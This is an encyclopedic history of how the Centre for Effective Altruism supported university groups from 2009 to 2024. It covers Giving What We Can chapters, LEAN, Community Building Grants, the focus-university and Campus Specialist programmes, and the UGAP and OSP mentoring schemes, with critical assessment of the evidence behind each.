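# How the Centre for Effective Altruism's support for university groups developed, 2009 to 2026

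## Student chapters and the first central support, 2009 to 2017

Effective altruism is a philosophical idea and a social movement. Its followers use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others as much as possible, then try to act on the answer, usually through the charities they give to or the careers they choose. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity founded in 2011, supports this community by running conferences and an online forum and by helping the people who organise local groups. Some of these groups serve a city or country, and many are at universities. CEA first gave university groups advice and small sums of money, and later added mentoring programmes, salaries for organisers and a team that worked only with these groups.

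A university group is a student society whose organisers collect names at the activities fair when the academic year starts. During term they hold discussions, invite speakers and run career workshops, and many groups also run a fundraiser or a campaign for pledges to donate. At Tulane University, for instance, an early group's weekly meetings included a topic, an activity to help people think about it, and unstructured time to talk.

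At the end of 2016, CEA told donors in *Fundraising for 2017* that most of the value of groups comes from how their members will use their careers, and students have mostly not settled on a career yet. An older argument for funding student groups was about donations. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give at least 10 percent of their income, published one member's calculation that persuading one other person to pledge would double the member's impact, and persuading one more every year for life would multiply it about fifty times. Both arguments hold only if the student would have done something different without the group, and nobody who supported groups in these years found a good way to check that.

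### The first chapters

The philosophers Toby Ord and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in Oxford in November 2009, and its student chapters were among the earliest effective altruism student groups. After a year, Giving What We Can had 64 members, with pledges worth $21 million. It had no full-time staff until the summer of 2012, so the chapters at first relied on volunteers both locally and in the central organisation.

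Students at Rutgers University in New Jersey started the first American chapter in December 2010, and HuffPost covered the launch as national news in *Rutgers Students Launch Movement, Promise Half Of Salary To Charities For Life*. The philosopher Peter Singer gave the opening lecture, and a chapter at Princeton, where he was then a professor, held its first event the following April, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. Even a few recruits looked valuable at the time. Someone who earned $60,000 a year for 40 years and gave away a tenth would give $240,000, enough to save about 480 lives at the $500 or so per life that supporters then estimated. Charity evaluators have since put that cost at several thousand dollars. Starting a chapter could still be slow. The member who worked out the fifty-fold multiplier tried for two years before one started in Belfast, then helped set up another at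 Glasgow.

A second organisation, 80,000 Hours, launched in 2011 to give career advice. According to CEA's *Our history*, CEA was formed the same year as an umbrella for the two organisations. Some student groups took the 80,000 Hours name, but the organisation put most of its effort into online content and advice over Skype. 80,000 Hours' *Introducing THINK* (2012) mentions in-person events only at Oxford, Princeton and Yale.

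The first attempt to start many groups at once came from outside CEA. The High Impact Network (THINK), a volunteer project, planned to work primarily through college student groups, according to Idealist's *The High Impact Network*. Raymond Arnold (2012), in *The High Impact Network (THINK)*, announced the launch that August and reported six directors and about 30 volunteers, who together put in 170 hours a week, or under five hours each. They had emailed around a thousand students who were already active in charity or student groups, and they wrote ready-made meetings, called "modules", for new organisers to use. *Strategic/Effective Altruism Network*, a recruiting notice for what seems to be the same project before it was named, promised material that a bright student could present without already knowing the ideas.

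Arnold counted 20 meetups about to launch and 30 more under discussion. One reader found little sign on the website of 20 well-organised groups three weeks from opening. Arnold conceded that the 50 ranged from "might possibly happen" to very strong, and expected that some would not flourish. According to the EA Forum, THINK had around 25 volunteers and a presence on about a dozen American campuses over roughly its first two years. The sceptical reader seems to have been closer to right, although the two counts are not quite comparable because some of Arnold's meetups were abroad or off campus. THINK's activity then declined, and its chapters passed to a newer body, the Local Effective Altruism Network (LEAN).

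LEAN grew out of a 2013 grassroots effort, and Tom Ash set it up in 2014. Its staff looked for interested people in places that had no group and urged them to start one, a practice known as seeding. They then gave the new group a website, an email address and an account on the events site Meetup. LEAN's manager, Richenda (2017), wrote in *2017 LEAN statement* that it supported over 350 groups. A few months earlier, CEA had counted just over 70 student and local groups worldwide. The most likely explanation for the difference is that LEAN counted every "presence", including places with a web page and one willing person. *Local Effective Altruism Network's New Focus for 2019* later claimed that LEAN had seeded over 100 groups. One commenter on Richenda's statement had found a local group in poor shape and struggled to get help with it until some time in 2017. The commenter argued that LEAN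 and CEA should seed groups only if someone motivated would run them and someone experienced would mentor them.

In German-speaking countries, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), which started in Switzerland in 2013, offered leaflets, speakers, advice to organisers and one or two regional meetings a year. Within CEA, two teams were by then supporting groups separately. Giving What We Can still looked after its chapters, while Effective Altruism Outreach ran EA Build, a project to grow local groups.

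### The merger of 2016

By early 2016 these organisations were dividing tasks month by month in a joint plan, *Local EA Groups*. LEAN took on the newsletter, monthly video calls, websites and a survey of organisers. Giving What We Can took on mentoring, a formal affiliation process for groups, and building interest at ten universities. Effective Altruism Outreach was to handle small-grant applications and speaker requests, while EAF was to handle translation and a meeting of group leaders. The work still overlapped considerably. LEAN and Giving What We Can were both assigned seeding, and three of the four organisations were holding their own Skype calls with groups. *Local EA Groups* listed duplicated work as one way the arrangement might fail.

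CEA removed part of the overlap that July. Until then it had been a federation of five largely autonomous teams. In *Some organisational changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2016) announced that four of them, including Giving What We Can and Effective Altruism Outreach, would merge under one management, while 80,000 Hours stayed independent. He gave group support as an example of the confusion under the old structure, since EA Build and Giving What We Can were both trying to help local groups grow. CEA would now encourage new groups to call themselves effective altruism groups, though founders who preferred the Giving What We Can name could keep it.

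After the merger, several people still shared the work of supporting groups. In September CEA began a pilot of "high-touch" support for a few student chapters, which MacAskill's *CEA Update* (2016) describes only as more in-depth. At the end of the year CEA still listed a chapters team of three, Peter Buckley, Jon Courtney and Harri Besceli, who called organisers, sent out money, books and t-shirts, and put groups in touch with speakers. The team had less capacity than that list suggests. Buckley had also helped to run a summer fellowship, and *CEA update, October 2016* has Courtney joining a project to found an academic institute at Oxford and Besceli working as an intern. In February 2017 CEA moved all its remaining teams, including chapter support, into one division with common measures of success (*CEA update, February 2017*). By that summer Besceli, as Local Groups Coordinator, was the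 only person providing CEA's support for groups.

That job title comes from a joint overview that CEA, LEAN and EAF published to help organisers decide whom to ask. The overview dates from the middle of 2017, since Richenda, who took over LEAN in March, appears in it as manager and CEA promises a new funding process by the end of August. CEA offered one-to-one mentoring, money and a shared folder of materials. LEAN offered the websites, other technical help, guides, group calls and personal advice, and EAF covered the German-speaking region. The three jointly ran a newsletter, a Facebook group for organisers and an annual survey. They did not separate university groups from city groups, although LEAN said it adapted its advice to each. CEA's pilot for student chapters seems to be the closest it came in these years to a service only for university groups.

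The three-way arrangement lasted about two years. CEA reported in *Update on CEA's group support and EA Community Building Grants* (2019) that LEAN and EAF had both moved away from directly supporting organisers by July 2019.

### What CEA did and counted in 2017

During 2017 CEA also began spending more time on the most established groups and less on "basic, blanket support" for all groups, according to *CEA's 2017 review and 2018 plans* (2017), posted on 18 December. This was possible because LEAN and EAF could provide basic support. CEA also thought it had put more energy in the past into growth than into the people who had already joined, and it suspected that the most engaged groups provided many times the value of an average one.

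Group leaders came to the Oxford office as interns and developed projects for their groups with one-to-one help. Volunteers helped CEA hold regular video calls with 35 groups through a mentoring programme it ran with the Cambridge group. CEA gave groups $40,000, much less than the £370,000 it awarded to 21 projects that year through a separate scheme, EA Grants. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of this work, had granted CEA $2.5 million. *CEA update, August 2017* announced that CEA planned to pass on about half of this, partly to local groups. Open Philanthropy also expected the grant to fund additional support for local groups.

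CEA also changed how it measured groups' success. At the start of the year it judged them mainly by how many people took the Giving What We Can pledge, and a few weeks earlier it had been considering grants to chapters specifically to encourage pledges. Pledges had the advantage of being countable. In an update on January 2017, Will MacAskill reported that 51 people had first heard of Giving What We Can through chapters, in a campaign that brought in 318 new members. He also acknowledged public criticism of the pledge and confusion about it. Over the year CEA put less emphasis on recruitment and began to present the pledge as a serious lifetime commitment that people should consider thoroughly, so counting pledges no longer seemed the right way to judge a student group. The measure had already been a poor fit, because CEA was telling donors that the value of groups lay in careers.

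From the autumn, CEA instead counted the members it referred to 80,000 Hours for individual careers coaching. It referred 25 in the first months of the academic year, and 15 of them had received coaching or were going to. Of those 15, one was spending a month at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, another was doing contract work for CEA, and a third was due to attend a follow-up event. CEA said it was too early to judge the long-term effects.

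Referrals are closer than pledges to what CEA said it cared about, but their number depended on how much coaching 80,000 Hours could offer. 80,000 Hours had less time for coaching while it reviewed its own work, so CEA postponed further efforts to find candidates. A referral also shows only that a student wanted advice, not that the group or the advice changed the student's career. CEA admitted that it had not systematically reviewed its group support for 2017, partly because its priorities, and therefore its measures, had changed during the year. It hoped to learn more from a study that LEAN was finishing.

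### Did the support help?

LEAN surveyed organisers and members of 98 groups in mid-2017 and interviewed more than 30 organisers. It released the results around March 2018, and Rethink Charity's *Donor Briefing 03/2018* (2018) called them the most comprehensive empirical investigation of local groups to date. Rethink Charity was LEAN's parent organisation, so this evidence came from outside CEA but not from a disinterested party.

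Of the organisers who answered, 94 percent rated practical support and new ideas useful or very useful, 83 percent said the same of written guides, 78 percent of personal feedback and 54 percent of group calls. Only 31 percent gave those ratings to a mentoring programme that LEAN had just restarted, and most of the rest were neutral. But the programme had only nine pairs of participants, so few respondents can have used it.

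These are opinions, and organisers often could not tell which organisation had provided which service. LEAN thought it nearly impossible to isolate the effect of any one of them. It considered a randomised trial, but concluded that the groups were too few and too different, and that being refused help might discourage organisers in the control group. So there is decent evidence that organisers wanted and valued support, but none that it helped their groups achieve more.

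The survey is more informative about CEA's decision to concentrate on established groups. The median group had 10 members, while the three largest accounted for more than half of the 4,280 members that organisers reported. That total is exaggerated, since at least one big group counted everyone in its Facebook group. Large groups' share of the membership seems to support CEA's decision, but their members were, if anything, slightly less likely to take the pledge or plan a career around effective altruism. One group of 35 people ranked in the top five on four measures. LEAN also pointed out that a group's total output does not show where the next hour of help should go. If $500 worth of staff time leads a small group to produce three extra pledges, each worth $10,000, that may be a better use of money than helping a group that already produces a hundred pledges.

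Small groups were fragile, though. Of 89 organisers, 30 thought their group was unlikely to keep functioning after the current organisers left, a serious problem for university groups, whose organisers graduate. London's experience suggested that employing a full-time organiser could help. The London group had employed one since 2016, and its social events grew from about five people every other month in 2014 to slightly more than 50 by the end of 2017. LEAN cautioned against attributing all the growth to the organiser or assuming that one would do as well in another city. But CEA was already looking into funding full-time organisers elsewhere, and in 2018 it began paying them through Community Building Grants.

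## Paid organisers and priority universities, 2018 to April 2022

CEA announced Community Building Grants (CBG) on 22 February 2018. The scheme offered between $5,000 and $100,000 to people who organised local groups, mainly so that volunteers could be paid to do the work full-time or part-time. The standard grant for a full-time organiser was $35,000 to live on for a year, plus $10,000 for the group's expenses. In *Announcing Effective Altruism Community Building Grants* (2018), CEA called the scheme an experiment in improving a few promising groups.

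CEA had considered similar plans before and rejected them. The community had been small, so groups struggled to attract enough regular members, and the best organisers would often have had to give up other valuable work. CEA also worried about entrenchment, because people rarely start a competing group where a stable one exists, and paying the organiser makes the first group even harder to replace. By 2018 CEA thought that the community had grown enough, that some groups were achieving more than it had expected, and that effective altruism needed talented people more than money. These changes did not directly address entrenchment, and a similar worry arose in 2022.

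To choose organisers, CEA asked whether it would be excited to have 10 or 100 more people like the applicant. It wanted people who knew effective altruism thoroughly, could attract others to it, and had good enough judgement to work largely unsupervised. It assessed groups by the commitment of their core members rather than by attendance. Harri Besceli, until then CEA's Local Groups Coordinator, interviewed the applicants. CEA made 22 offers in the first round, worth $623,000 in total, much more than it had planned to spend, partly because the applicants were better than it expected (CEA, 2018).

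CEA planned to judge the first year of each grant mainly by how many group members applied for internships or graduate programmes in priority areas and reached at least the interview stage. In later years it would count the members who went on to work in those areas. These measures were closer than coaching referrals to the career changes CEA cared about, but they depended on CEA's definition of a priority area, which it based on 80,000 Hours' list of recommended careers. A commenter on *EA Community Building Grants Update* (2018) objected that the list heavily favoured work on the far future, while 54 percent of respondents to a community survey put animal welfare, global poverty, mental health or climate change first. CEA replied that it was inclined to count anyone working at an organisation on 80,000 Hours' job board, which included global poverty and animal welfare organisations. CEA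 had itself warned that organisers judged this way might push members towards jobs that did not suit them.

### Who received the early grants

Oxford and Cambridge were among the first university groups to receive CEA grants. In October 2019 CEA renewed both grants for a year, paying for the equivalent of 1.6 full-time organisers at Oxford and 1.5 at Cambridge, according to *EA Community Building Grants* (2019). CEA also funded a student careers project that had grown out of the Oxford group. The other renewals in that batch went to groups in the Czech Republic, Sweden and Geneva. Stanford later had a full-time organiser, and in 2020 CEA made its first grants to groups at Brown, MIT, Yale and Harvard. Some of these grants were small; *Mid-year update (2020)* lists half-time pay for six months at Brown and three months at MIT.

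CEA made 30 grants worth $874,962 in 2019, according to *CEA's 2019 annual review*. The programme cost $1.32 million in 2020 and paid for the equivalent of 20 full-time organisers across 20 groups. The allocation varied by group, with two in New York and half of one at several university groups.

The results are hard to judge. In its review of 2020, CEA described a survey of 145 members of groups that had received ten of the major 2019 grants. It judged that 86 of them had taken significant action based on a good understanding of effective altruism, and rated the group's influence on these 86 as strong in 3 cases, moderate in 19 and weak in 64. Even among the weak cases, one person had taken a job that they said they would not have considered without the group. But CEA did the rating itself, had no comparison with unfunded groups, and received fewer responses than it had expected.

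The examples from single universities have similar problems. At Brown, the number of "highly engaged" members went from none to 37 within a year of the grant, but the organiser decided who counted as highly engaged. Stanford's group had 195 people, including some from other groups, in its 2020 introductory fellowships, which are reading and discussion courses of about eight weeks. CEA gave much of the credit to Kuhan Jeyapragasan, the organiser it was paying, but acknowledged that several committed graduate students had joined at about the same time and that a new research initiative on campus had helped.

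### The Groups team

CEA's Groups team formed some time between the summer of 2017, when Besceli was working alone, and July 2019. *EA Groups Newsletter September 22, 2018* still directed organisers seeking individual calls to one person at CEA and one at each of three other organisations. By July 2019, the team had three members: Katie Glass, who was Head of Groups; Besceli, who ran CBG; and Alex Barry, who advised groups of every kind.

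The team then shrank a little. In *CEA's plans for 2020* (2020), Max Dalton, the new executive director, listed two full-time staff, Glass and Besceli, and a part-time contractor, Catherine Low. Dalton planned to hire someone to develop advice and materials solely for university groups, because CEA had found these groups especially good at engaging new people. This seems to be the first plan for a permanent university post within the team.

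CEA hired Huw Thomas for the post at the end of 2020. He had led the Oxford student group, funded by a CBG. At the same time, Joan Gass, CEA's managing director, took over the groups work from Glass, who moved to another team. Dalton wanted one person to be responsible for each of CEA's goals, and Gass was responsible for recruitment. *CEA update, Q4 2020* (2021) gives the 2021 target as 125 newly involved students and young professionals, 30 of them from 15 highly ranked universities. CEA estimated that only 18 people from such universities had become highly engaged in 2020.

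In 2021, Jeyapragasan and Will Payne, a former Oxford organiser, joined to manage organisers at selected universities, and Jessica McCurdy, a former Yale organiser, joined to build a programme for volunteers at any university. Rob Gledhill took over CBG that September after Besceli stepped down. University work did not yet have its own team, but staff came to describe four sub-teams within Groups: one for full-time university organisers, one for full-time city and national organisers, one for volunteers everywhere, and McCurdy's programme, which helped students launch new groups.

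### Seventeen universities and sixteen places

CEA stopped taking new CBG applications, apart from urgent ones, on 28 August 2020 to improve how it chose and evaluated grants. It hoped to reopen applications around January 2021 but did not do so. During 2020 it had helped the New York and Cambridge groups advertise for organisers, which led to three full-time hires that CEA rated highly. These searches took too much staff time for CEA to run them for every group.

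On 12 May 2021, CEA announced that it would limit CBG to 17 universities and 16 cities and countries. Thirteen universities were American: Brown, Caltech, Columbia, Georgetown, Harvard, MIT, Princeton, Stanford, Swarthmore, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania and Yale. The others were Oxford, Cambridge, the London School of Economics and the University of Hong Kong. CEA called them focus universities and had chosen them mainly for their record of producing influential graduates, such as Nobel prize winners, politicians and major philanthropists. It also gave some weight to rankings, regions of growing influence, and each group's record and plans.

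CEA used a different criterion for the cities and countries, choosing them by how many highly engaged people already lived there. CBG was still one programme, but it now had separate lists for universities and for places. CEA was paying organisers in 16 groups at the time, and 13 of those groups were on the lists.

Other organisers who wanted a salary had to apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which had not previously paid local organisers because CEA's Community Building Grants (CBG) programme did. CEA would usually advise EAIF on these applications, but EAIF would decide. Groups outside the lists could still get advice, materials and money for running costs from CEA.

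Some readers thought CEA had chosen the wrong places. One argued that the largest communities had grown because they already had capable organisers, so CEA would do more good in cities such as Seattle or Warsaw, where something seemed to be holding growth back. CEA agreed that such cities might have as much potential, but about half the communities on its list had no paid organiser either, and it wanted to fill those gaps first. Another reader asked why CEA did not hire more staff and fund more groups. CEA answered that it needed to learn what full-time organising should look like before expanding it. That is a reasonable argument for a pilot, but the pilot had to last long enough for CEA to learn from it, and the university half lasted less than a year.

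### Growth in 2021

Activity at the focus universities rose quickly at first. Thirteen of the 17 had at least one paid organiser for the 2021–22 academic year, up from six the year before, according to *Many groups metrics have grown by 100% to 400% in the past year* (2021). To find applicants, CEA had run two retreats and an eight-week summer programme that paid potential organisers to plan for their groups. CEA also credited another organisation, the Student Careers Team, for encouraging students to apply.

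Most of these organisers were students working a few hours a week. CEA had approved 24 grants at focus universities, which together paid for the equivalent of 7.4 full-time jobs, an average of less than a third of a job per grant. Columbia's four organisers together made up three-quarters of a full-time job, and Cambridge was the only university where a new grant paid for a full-time organiser.

CEA estimated that around 970 people started a fellowship, in person or online, in the third quarter of 2021, compared with 184 in the same quarter of 2020. CEA thought most of this growth was real but acknowledged that it was also counting a larger share of the fellowships that took place. It had participant numbers for only half of the in-person introductory fellowships and used the median for the rest. Participation clearly grew, but perhaps less than fivefold, and the figures don't measure whether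 participants did anything differently afterwards.

CEA's total staff nearly doubled over the same year. In *CEA grew a lot in the past year* (2021), CEA said one of its questions for the coming months was how to avoid "displacing even better community building efforts".

### The Campus Specialist programme

In the autumn of 2021 CEA began to replace CBG at the focus universities with the Campus Specialist programme, and it advertised the jobs widely on 14 December in *A huge opportunity for impact* (2021). CEA had already argued that most students have not settled on a career, and it now added that the top universities gather an unusual number of very talented people. It relied partly on an Open Philanthropy survey of 217 people whom the funder expected to have especially valuable careers from a longtermist perspective, which gives great weight to the far future. These people named local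 groups more often than anything else among their biggest influences, and most of that influence came from university groups. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40 to 55 percent of the impact that the survey attributed to groups of any kind.

This is good evidence that university groups had mattered to people the funder already thought promising, but weaker evidence for paying more organisers. The survey did not cover students who joined a group and then lost interest, and students at those four universities would have had unusually good prospects even without a group.

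CEA also estimated that each year of a Campus Specialist's work was worth about $80 million. It assumed that a specialist would help produce ten highly engaged graduates a year, that each would create $2 million of additional value a year for 40 years, and that value should be discounted by 20 percent for each year of delay. CEA added that many of these graduates would have entered similar careers anyway, which would reduce the figure several-fold. The $2 million was based on a rough estimate from 80,000 Hours, so the total is better read as a recruiting argument than as a measurement.

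The terms were much better than CBG's. A specialist would be a CEA employee for at least two years, with a starting salary of $66,900 to $80,000 in the United States or £42,200 to £46,300 in Britain, even without work experience. CEA promised an adviser and regular feedback, and let specialists spend 30 percent of their hours on other projects. Anyone it had to dismiss early would get six months' salary. Students could take a paid internship instead, working part-time during term or up to full-time in a vacation or a semester off.

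CEA was trying to correct what it saw as its own mistakes. It apologised for making grants for only a year at a time, which had left some organisers afraid of losing their income and career if they fell short of standards they could not see. It also admitted that it had given university groups no clear strategy and their organisers too little help. Longer contracts might also prevent groups from collapsing. Stanford's group had gone quiet in 2016 when its members graduated, and for a few years it had only one active member.

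Each specialist was to found or expand a Campus Centre, a large university group with an office and several full-time staff. CEA wanted at least a dozen centres by 2024, each helping eight or more people a year to start careers working on the problems it considered most important. It closed the programme four months after advertising the jobs.

### The decision of April 2022

On 13 April 2022, CEA announced that it was ending the Campus Specialist programme and the internship, along with its special support for focus universities. It referred people who wanted to be paid as organisers to two new fellowships at Open Philanthropy. The University Organizer Fellowship paid full-time and part-time organisers at any university, including those whose groups focused on longtermism or rationality. The Century Fellowship offered two years of support, worth over $100,000 a year, to a small number of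 people early in their careers who wanted to improve the long-term future. Organisers could still apply to EAIF.

CEA said that the change was in who provided the funding and did not reflect a lower opinion of the work. The main reason it gave was that the Groups team had taken on too much. Over the previous year, the team had tried to serve focus universities, new university groups, and city and national groups, which all had different needs. The head of the team had spent much of the year hiring and too little time on campuses. Demand for basic services at focus universities had more than tripled, so new staff spent their time keeping up with calls, retreats and grant applications. In roughly the second half of 2021, the team assessed over 50 funding applications and answered 200 requests for calls, which left little time to try anything new.

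The Campus Specialist programme had also worked less well than CEA hoped. Organisers had asked for more management and more secure careers, but weekly remote management calls helped them less than expected. Hiring for a Campus Centre took six months, so CEA was slow to find out what worked. Some staff were more interested in projects that did not belong in a Groups team, such as recruiting people directly into AI safety. CEA thought the right person to lead this work might be someone who had already built a successful Campus Centre, but hardly anyone had done so yet.

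CEA also worried about crowding out other organisations, which might not try their own ideas if CEA appeared to own all support for groups. It thought there was some evidence that this had happened at focus universities during the year, but did not say what the evidence was. The worry resembles CEA's fear of entrenchment in 2018, except that CEA was now the incumbent. Crowding out cannot have been complete, because CEA's case for leaving also depended on how much organisers valued the help that others were giving them.

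### How strong was the evidence?

In January 2022 CEA asked full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford to rate 13 kinds of CEA support and 8 kinds of support from elsewhere on a scale from 1 to 7. CEA's support averaged 4.2 and the other support averaged 5.1. The other providers included Lightcone, which had hosted a winter retreat, the Global Challenges Project, which advised student groups, and individual grantmakers at EAIF and Open Philanthropy. CEA also surveyed organisers of less developed groups at focus universities who had attended a meeting that month. They gave CEA's support an average of 4.8 and other support 5.4. The full-time organisers found calls with CEA staff less useful than calls with other people, and the organisers of less developed groups preferred longer or more narrowly focused retreats to CEA's short ones.

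CEA gave several reasons to treat the scores with caution. It had divided its own services into smaller parts than those of other organisations, which may have lowered each part's score. Some of its retreats were meant for less involved students, not for the full-time organisers who rated them. A low average might also be acceptable if a service was very useful to a few people and the rest could easily ignore it.

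The sample was also very small. CEA published the sums of the scores as well as the averages, and dividing the sums by the averages gives about 59 ratings of CEA's services and 39 of other people's from the full-time organisers, which could have come from as few as five respondents. They could answer anonymously, but that may not have reassured anyone in such a small group, and CEA, EAIF and Open Philanthropy were all possible sources of their next grant. One reader asked how CEA had worded the questions and introduced the scale, which the announcement did not explain. Still, the gap was in the same direction in both surveys, and CEA had no obvious reason to make its own work look worse.

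CEA's claim that it was doing better with its other two audiences has less support. For new university groups, it cited the University Group Accelerator Program (UGAP), the mentoring scheme that had grown out of McCurdy's work. CEA said UGAP had supported 32 groups and had a rating of 9.1 out of 10. But an update CEA had posted six days earlier shows that the 9.1 came from the autumn pilot, which had only seven groups. The score does not cover the some 30 groups that joined the spring round.

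For city and national groups, CEA cited a rise from +28 to +65 in the net promoter score among CBG recipients. This score is based on how likely people say they are, from 0 to 10, to recommend something. It is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 0 to 6, so it can range from −100 to +100. The programme was small enough that a few people could account for most of the rise. Gledhill had called 22 recipients on taking over, and if all 22 had answered both times, eight of them moving up one category (from 0–6 to 7–8, or from 7–8 to 9–10) would explain nearly all of it. The rise does fit with what CEA had changed, since Gledhill was holding around 45 calls a quarter and CEA was giving more help with hiring.

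These scores cannot be compared directly across the three audiences, because CEA asked focus university organisers how useful each service was and asked the others whether they would recommend a programme. They also do not measure what happened to students. CEA's one rough comparison of impact, an internal analysis, suggested that one of its strongest national groups, in Israel, was having about as much impact as the strong university group at Oxford. This gave CEA a reason to keep supporting national groups but not to withdraw from Oxford.

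The ratings do support the narrower conclusion that a few well-connected organisers at the most developed groups were getting better help elsewhere. That was probably reason enough for an overstretched team to stop. Moving the salaries to Open Philanthropy changed the source of the money less than it changed who chose the organisers and who, if anyone, managed them. Open Philanthropy had already provided about two-thirds of CEA's own funding in 2019.

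CEA kept UGAP and its small grants for running costs, which were open to groups at any university. It also kept CBG, but only for city and national groups.

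## A team for university groups alone, April 2022 to autumn 2024

CEA seems never to have announced a separate team for university groups, but who took over which job and how staff signed their posts show that one formed. In early April 2022, CEA still had a single groups team. *CEA Groups Q4 '21 & Q1 '22 update* (CEA Groups Team, Rothman and Gledhill, 2022) listed the team's two main areas of work as university groups and city and national groups. Gledhill managed the city and national programme. McCurdy had just gone from part-time to full-time on support for university groups, and Jesse Rothman had joined part-time to lead that work.

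Gass, the head of Groups, left in June to co-found an organisation for people who want technology policy jobs in Washington. Dalton (2022), in *CEA's Managing Director is leaving CEA*, named no single successor. Gledhill would continue the city and national work, and Rothman and McCurdy would continue UGAP. Two other staff, Catherine Low and Brian Tan, were giving general help to more than 250 groups of all kinds. This is the closest CEA came to describing a split, and Dalton presented it only as news of a colleague's departure.

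The new name followed within months. At the end of July McCurdy published advice from "the CEA groups team", but by late October staff were writing as "the CEA uni groups team". Rothman, McCurdy and colleagues (2022), in *CEA uni groups team updates*, gathered three posts from that autumn, one of them setting out the team's own strategy. (The forum account called Uni Groups Team is no help with the date. CEA opened it in June 2024 and gathered older posts under it.)

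It is unclear who led the team at first. Rothman's name comes first on two of the three posts, but McCurdy was the lead by the summer of 2023, and Rothman later answered questions about CEA's funding for city groups. The new team still described itself as part of the Groups team in 2023, and Gledhill became Head of Groups sometime before October of that year. He then left to run Effective Ventures UK, one of the two charities that CEA legally belonged to. McCurdy explained in *Why you should maybe apply to the CEA University Groups Team* that she would replace him and Joris Pijpers would replace her. University work therefore had its own staff, lead and strategy, but one person still oversaw it together with the city and national work.

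### Separate sources of money

The two kinds of group also began to get their money from different funders. In August 2022 the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) stopped accepting most applications from university groups, four months after CEA had mentioned EAIF as an option for organisers who wanted a salary. City and national groups could still apply. University organisers now had to apply to Open Philanthropy for pay, and to Open Philanthropy or CEA for running costs. EAIF made exceptions for projects that spanned several universities and for organisations that supported groups, and it planned to pass applications from animal welfare groups to a sister fund.

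EAIF's managers thought that student organisers had an outsized effect on the community's culture, so the funder choosing them should have time to think about strategy. EAIF had been too short of staff for months to do that. The managers admitted that they were partly deferring to Open Philanthropy, because they had not thought much about university groups. They also listed drawbacks. Open Philanthropy was accepting about 68 percent of applicants, compared with just under 85 percent at EAIF, and it would not hold monthly check-ins with organisers. Any mistake in its judgement would also affect more groups. By the end of the summer, most student organisers who wanted a salary had one funder to apply to, although CEA had worried in April about crowding out other organisations.

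### How the accelerator worked

UGAP became the new team's main programme. It was for students whose university had no effective altruism group or an inactive one, and was meant to turn a couple of interested people into a mid-sized group.

Students applied, preferably with a co-organiser. Most of the students CEA rejected could not yet discuss complicated effective altruism ideas well enough, and staff suggested that they learn more first. CEA paired accepted organisers with a mentor who had run a group before, and they met regularly for eight weeks. It also gave organisers a plan for their first semester, built around an introductory fellowship, with guides to recruiting students and training in leading discussions. CEA covered the group's expenses and offered the main organisers a stipend. By 2023 it held back part of the stipend until the end of the semester, to check that the organisers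 had met its requirements.

In UGAP's pilot in autumn 2021, 105 students completed a fellowship at seven universities, about 15 at each. Three of the new organisers went on to Lightcone's winter programme, one took the Giving What We Can pledge, and one attended a machine learning course run by the AI safety organisation Redwood. These results were modest, but UGAP cost much less than the Campus Specialist programme and was much easier to repeat. CEA mentored 208 organisers through it in 2022, about ten times as many as the year before.

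Demand grew faster than CEA had planned for. In the spring of 2022, around 30 groups took part and about 50 more registered an interest, and CEA doubted it could find mentors for them all. It therefore ran a two-week online starter programme before the autumn semester that was easier to get into than UGAP. Each group received a guide, attended an opening session on strategy and discussed its plans with a mentor. Groups could also attend workshops on outreach and reasoning. Groups from 81 universities in over 20 countries took part, and 56 of them continued into UGAP.

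Participants rated the starter programme 8.63 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend it, but CEA published a long list of its faults that October. CEA had used the mentor meetings partly to decide who should enter UGAP, so some organisers felt they were being interviewed when they had come for advice. Experienced organisers found the opening session repetitive. Posters and other materials arrived late or were of poor quality, and staff missed deadlines because they were going to events and training two new colleagues. CEA also thought it had encouraged a few students to start groups before they knew enough about effective altruism. The expected shortage of mentors did not occur, which removed the main reason for a separate programme.

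CEA still thought it had been right to grow quickly, because a smaller programme would have been tidier but reached fewer groups. That may be true, but CEA could not tell from the survey, which it ran before most groups had held any activities. The best evidence of an effect was that 20 respondents described changes to their group's strategy that CEA was enthusiastic about, usually changes towards CEA's own advice.

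### A programme for established groups

The team learned from the starter programme that it knew how to start a group but had much less to offer an established one. In November 2022 CEA announced that UGAP would take only new and revived groups, and that the Organizer Support Program (OSP), which CEA had tried on a very small scale, would offer mentoring to organisers at any university group. OSP had no stipend or standard plan, because organisers at established groups had found mentoring the most useful part of UGAP and a mentor could adapt to each group.

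CEA was also leaning towards making every group register before it could receive money for basic expenses. An organiser or adviser would have to show that they understood the core ideas, and each new organiser would have to apply again. CEA wanted to be sure that the students presenting effective altruism on campus could do so accurately.

A week later the crypto exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the best-known people in effective altruism and a major donor. Community projects had less money afterwards, and in 2023 CEA said it had raised its standard for organisers and was turning away some it would ideally have supported. City groups were affected too. Rothman said CEA had declined to fund an organiser in Berlin because the money might do more good in a country where it was not already funding several organisers.

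By the summer of 2023 the University Groups Team consisted of McCurdy, Pijpers and Jake McKinnon. They ran both mentoring programmes, made grants for running costs and hosted interns. In May they held a summit near London for experienced organisers. CEA's *University Group Organiser Summit* (2023) said the event would "kickstart renewed support" for strong groups. Participants rated it lower than similar events, though CEA thought it had led to useful cooperation, including a workshop for AI safety organisers.

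In late 2023 the team merged UGAP into OSP to reduce overheads. It also stopped guaranteeing stipends to organisers of new groups, because it believed the money could have more impact elsewhere. The merged programme offered three weeks of mentoring and workshops before the semester, and many organisers kept their mentor until the semester ended. *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been up To?* (CEA Groups Team, 2024) reported that 189 organisers from 34 countries took part in 2024.

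| Round | UGAP | OSP |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 33 organisers, 26 groups | 70 organisers, 57 groups |
| Autumn 2023 | 43 organisers, 29 groups | 68 organisers, 52 groups |
| Spring 2024 | merged into OSP | 98 organisers, 63 groups |
| Autumn 2024 | merged into OSP | 97 organisers, 66 groups |

The figures for 2024 cover organisers whom CEA accepted. Across both programmes, the team mentored roughly 200 organisers a year from 2022 to 2024. After the jump in 2022, the team changed what it offered but did not reach many more people. CEA thought, with some reason, that outsiders underestimated how widely its groups were spread. In 2023, only about a third of the groups were American.

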